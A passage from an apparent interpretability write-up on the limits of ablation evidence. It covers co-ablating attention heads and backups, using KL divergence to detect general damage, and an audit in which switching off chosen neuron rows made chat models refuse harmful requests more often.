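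Removing components together can also overstate their importance to a task, because general damage to the model can lower the score too. Deleting the name movers along with the eight heads chosen by AtP* reduced accuracy to 18%. But it also changed the model's predictions on unrelated text about five times as much as removing the documented backups did (a KL divergence of 0.47, against 0.09). The low score may therefore reflect general damage rather than a more thorough removal, so a removal test needs to include other tasks.

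Eswar and colleagues' audit shows that a successful edit can reveal little about the underlying mechanism. They used the two attribution methods to choose small sets of neuron rows in four chat models, then switched these off to make the models refuse harmful requests more often. Both methods' sets worked, even though their top rows overlapped by only 3 to 6%, so more than one set could produce the effect. In one model, they also switched off the same number of random rows in each layer. Switching off the chosen rows raised the refusal rate by 46 to 77 percentage points more than switching off the random ones, depending on the type of request, so the choice of rows still mattered.

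Eswar and colleagues call this redundancy, but it differs from the redundancy of backup heads. Switching off either set was enough to change the behaviour, whereas switching off only a head or only its backup changes little. The audit also added refusal instead of removing an ability, so it isn't evidence that models repair the loss of refusal.

A successful edit can't support a claim about the whole mechanism. Eswar and colleagues tested whether their sets were sufficient and whether random rows would do the same, but deliberately didn't test whether any set was necessary. A sufficient set may be all an editor needs to make a model refuse more often. But someone who claims that a capability is gone has to rule out every other set of parts that could still produce it. Conditional co-ablation can help find such sets, and a researcher can repeat it after adding each newly found head to S, but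 it only detects compensation on the prompts tested.
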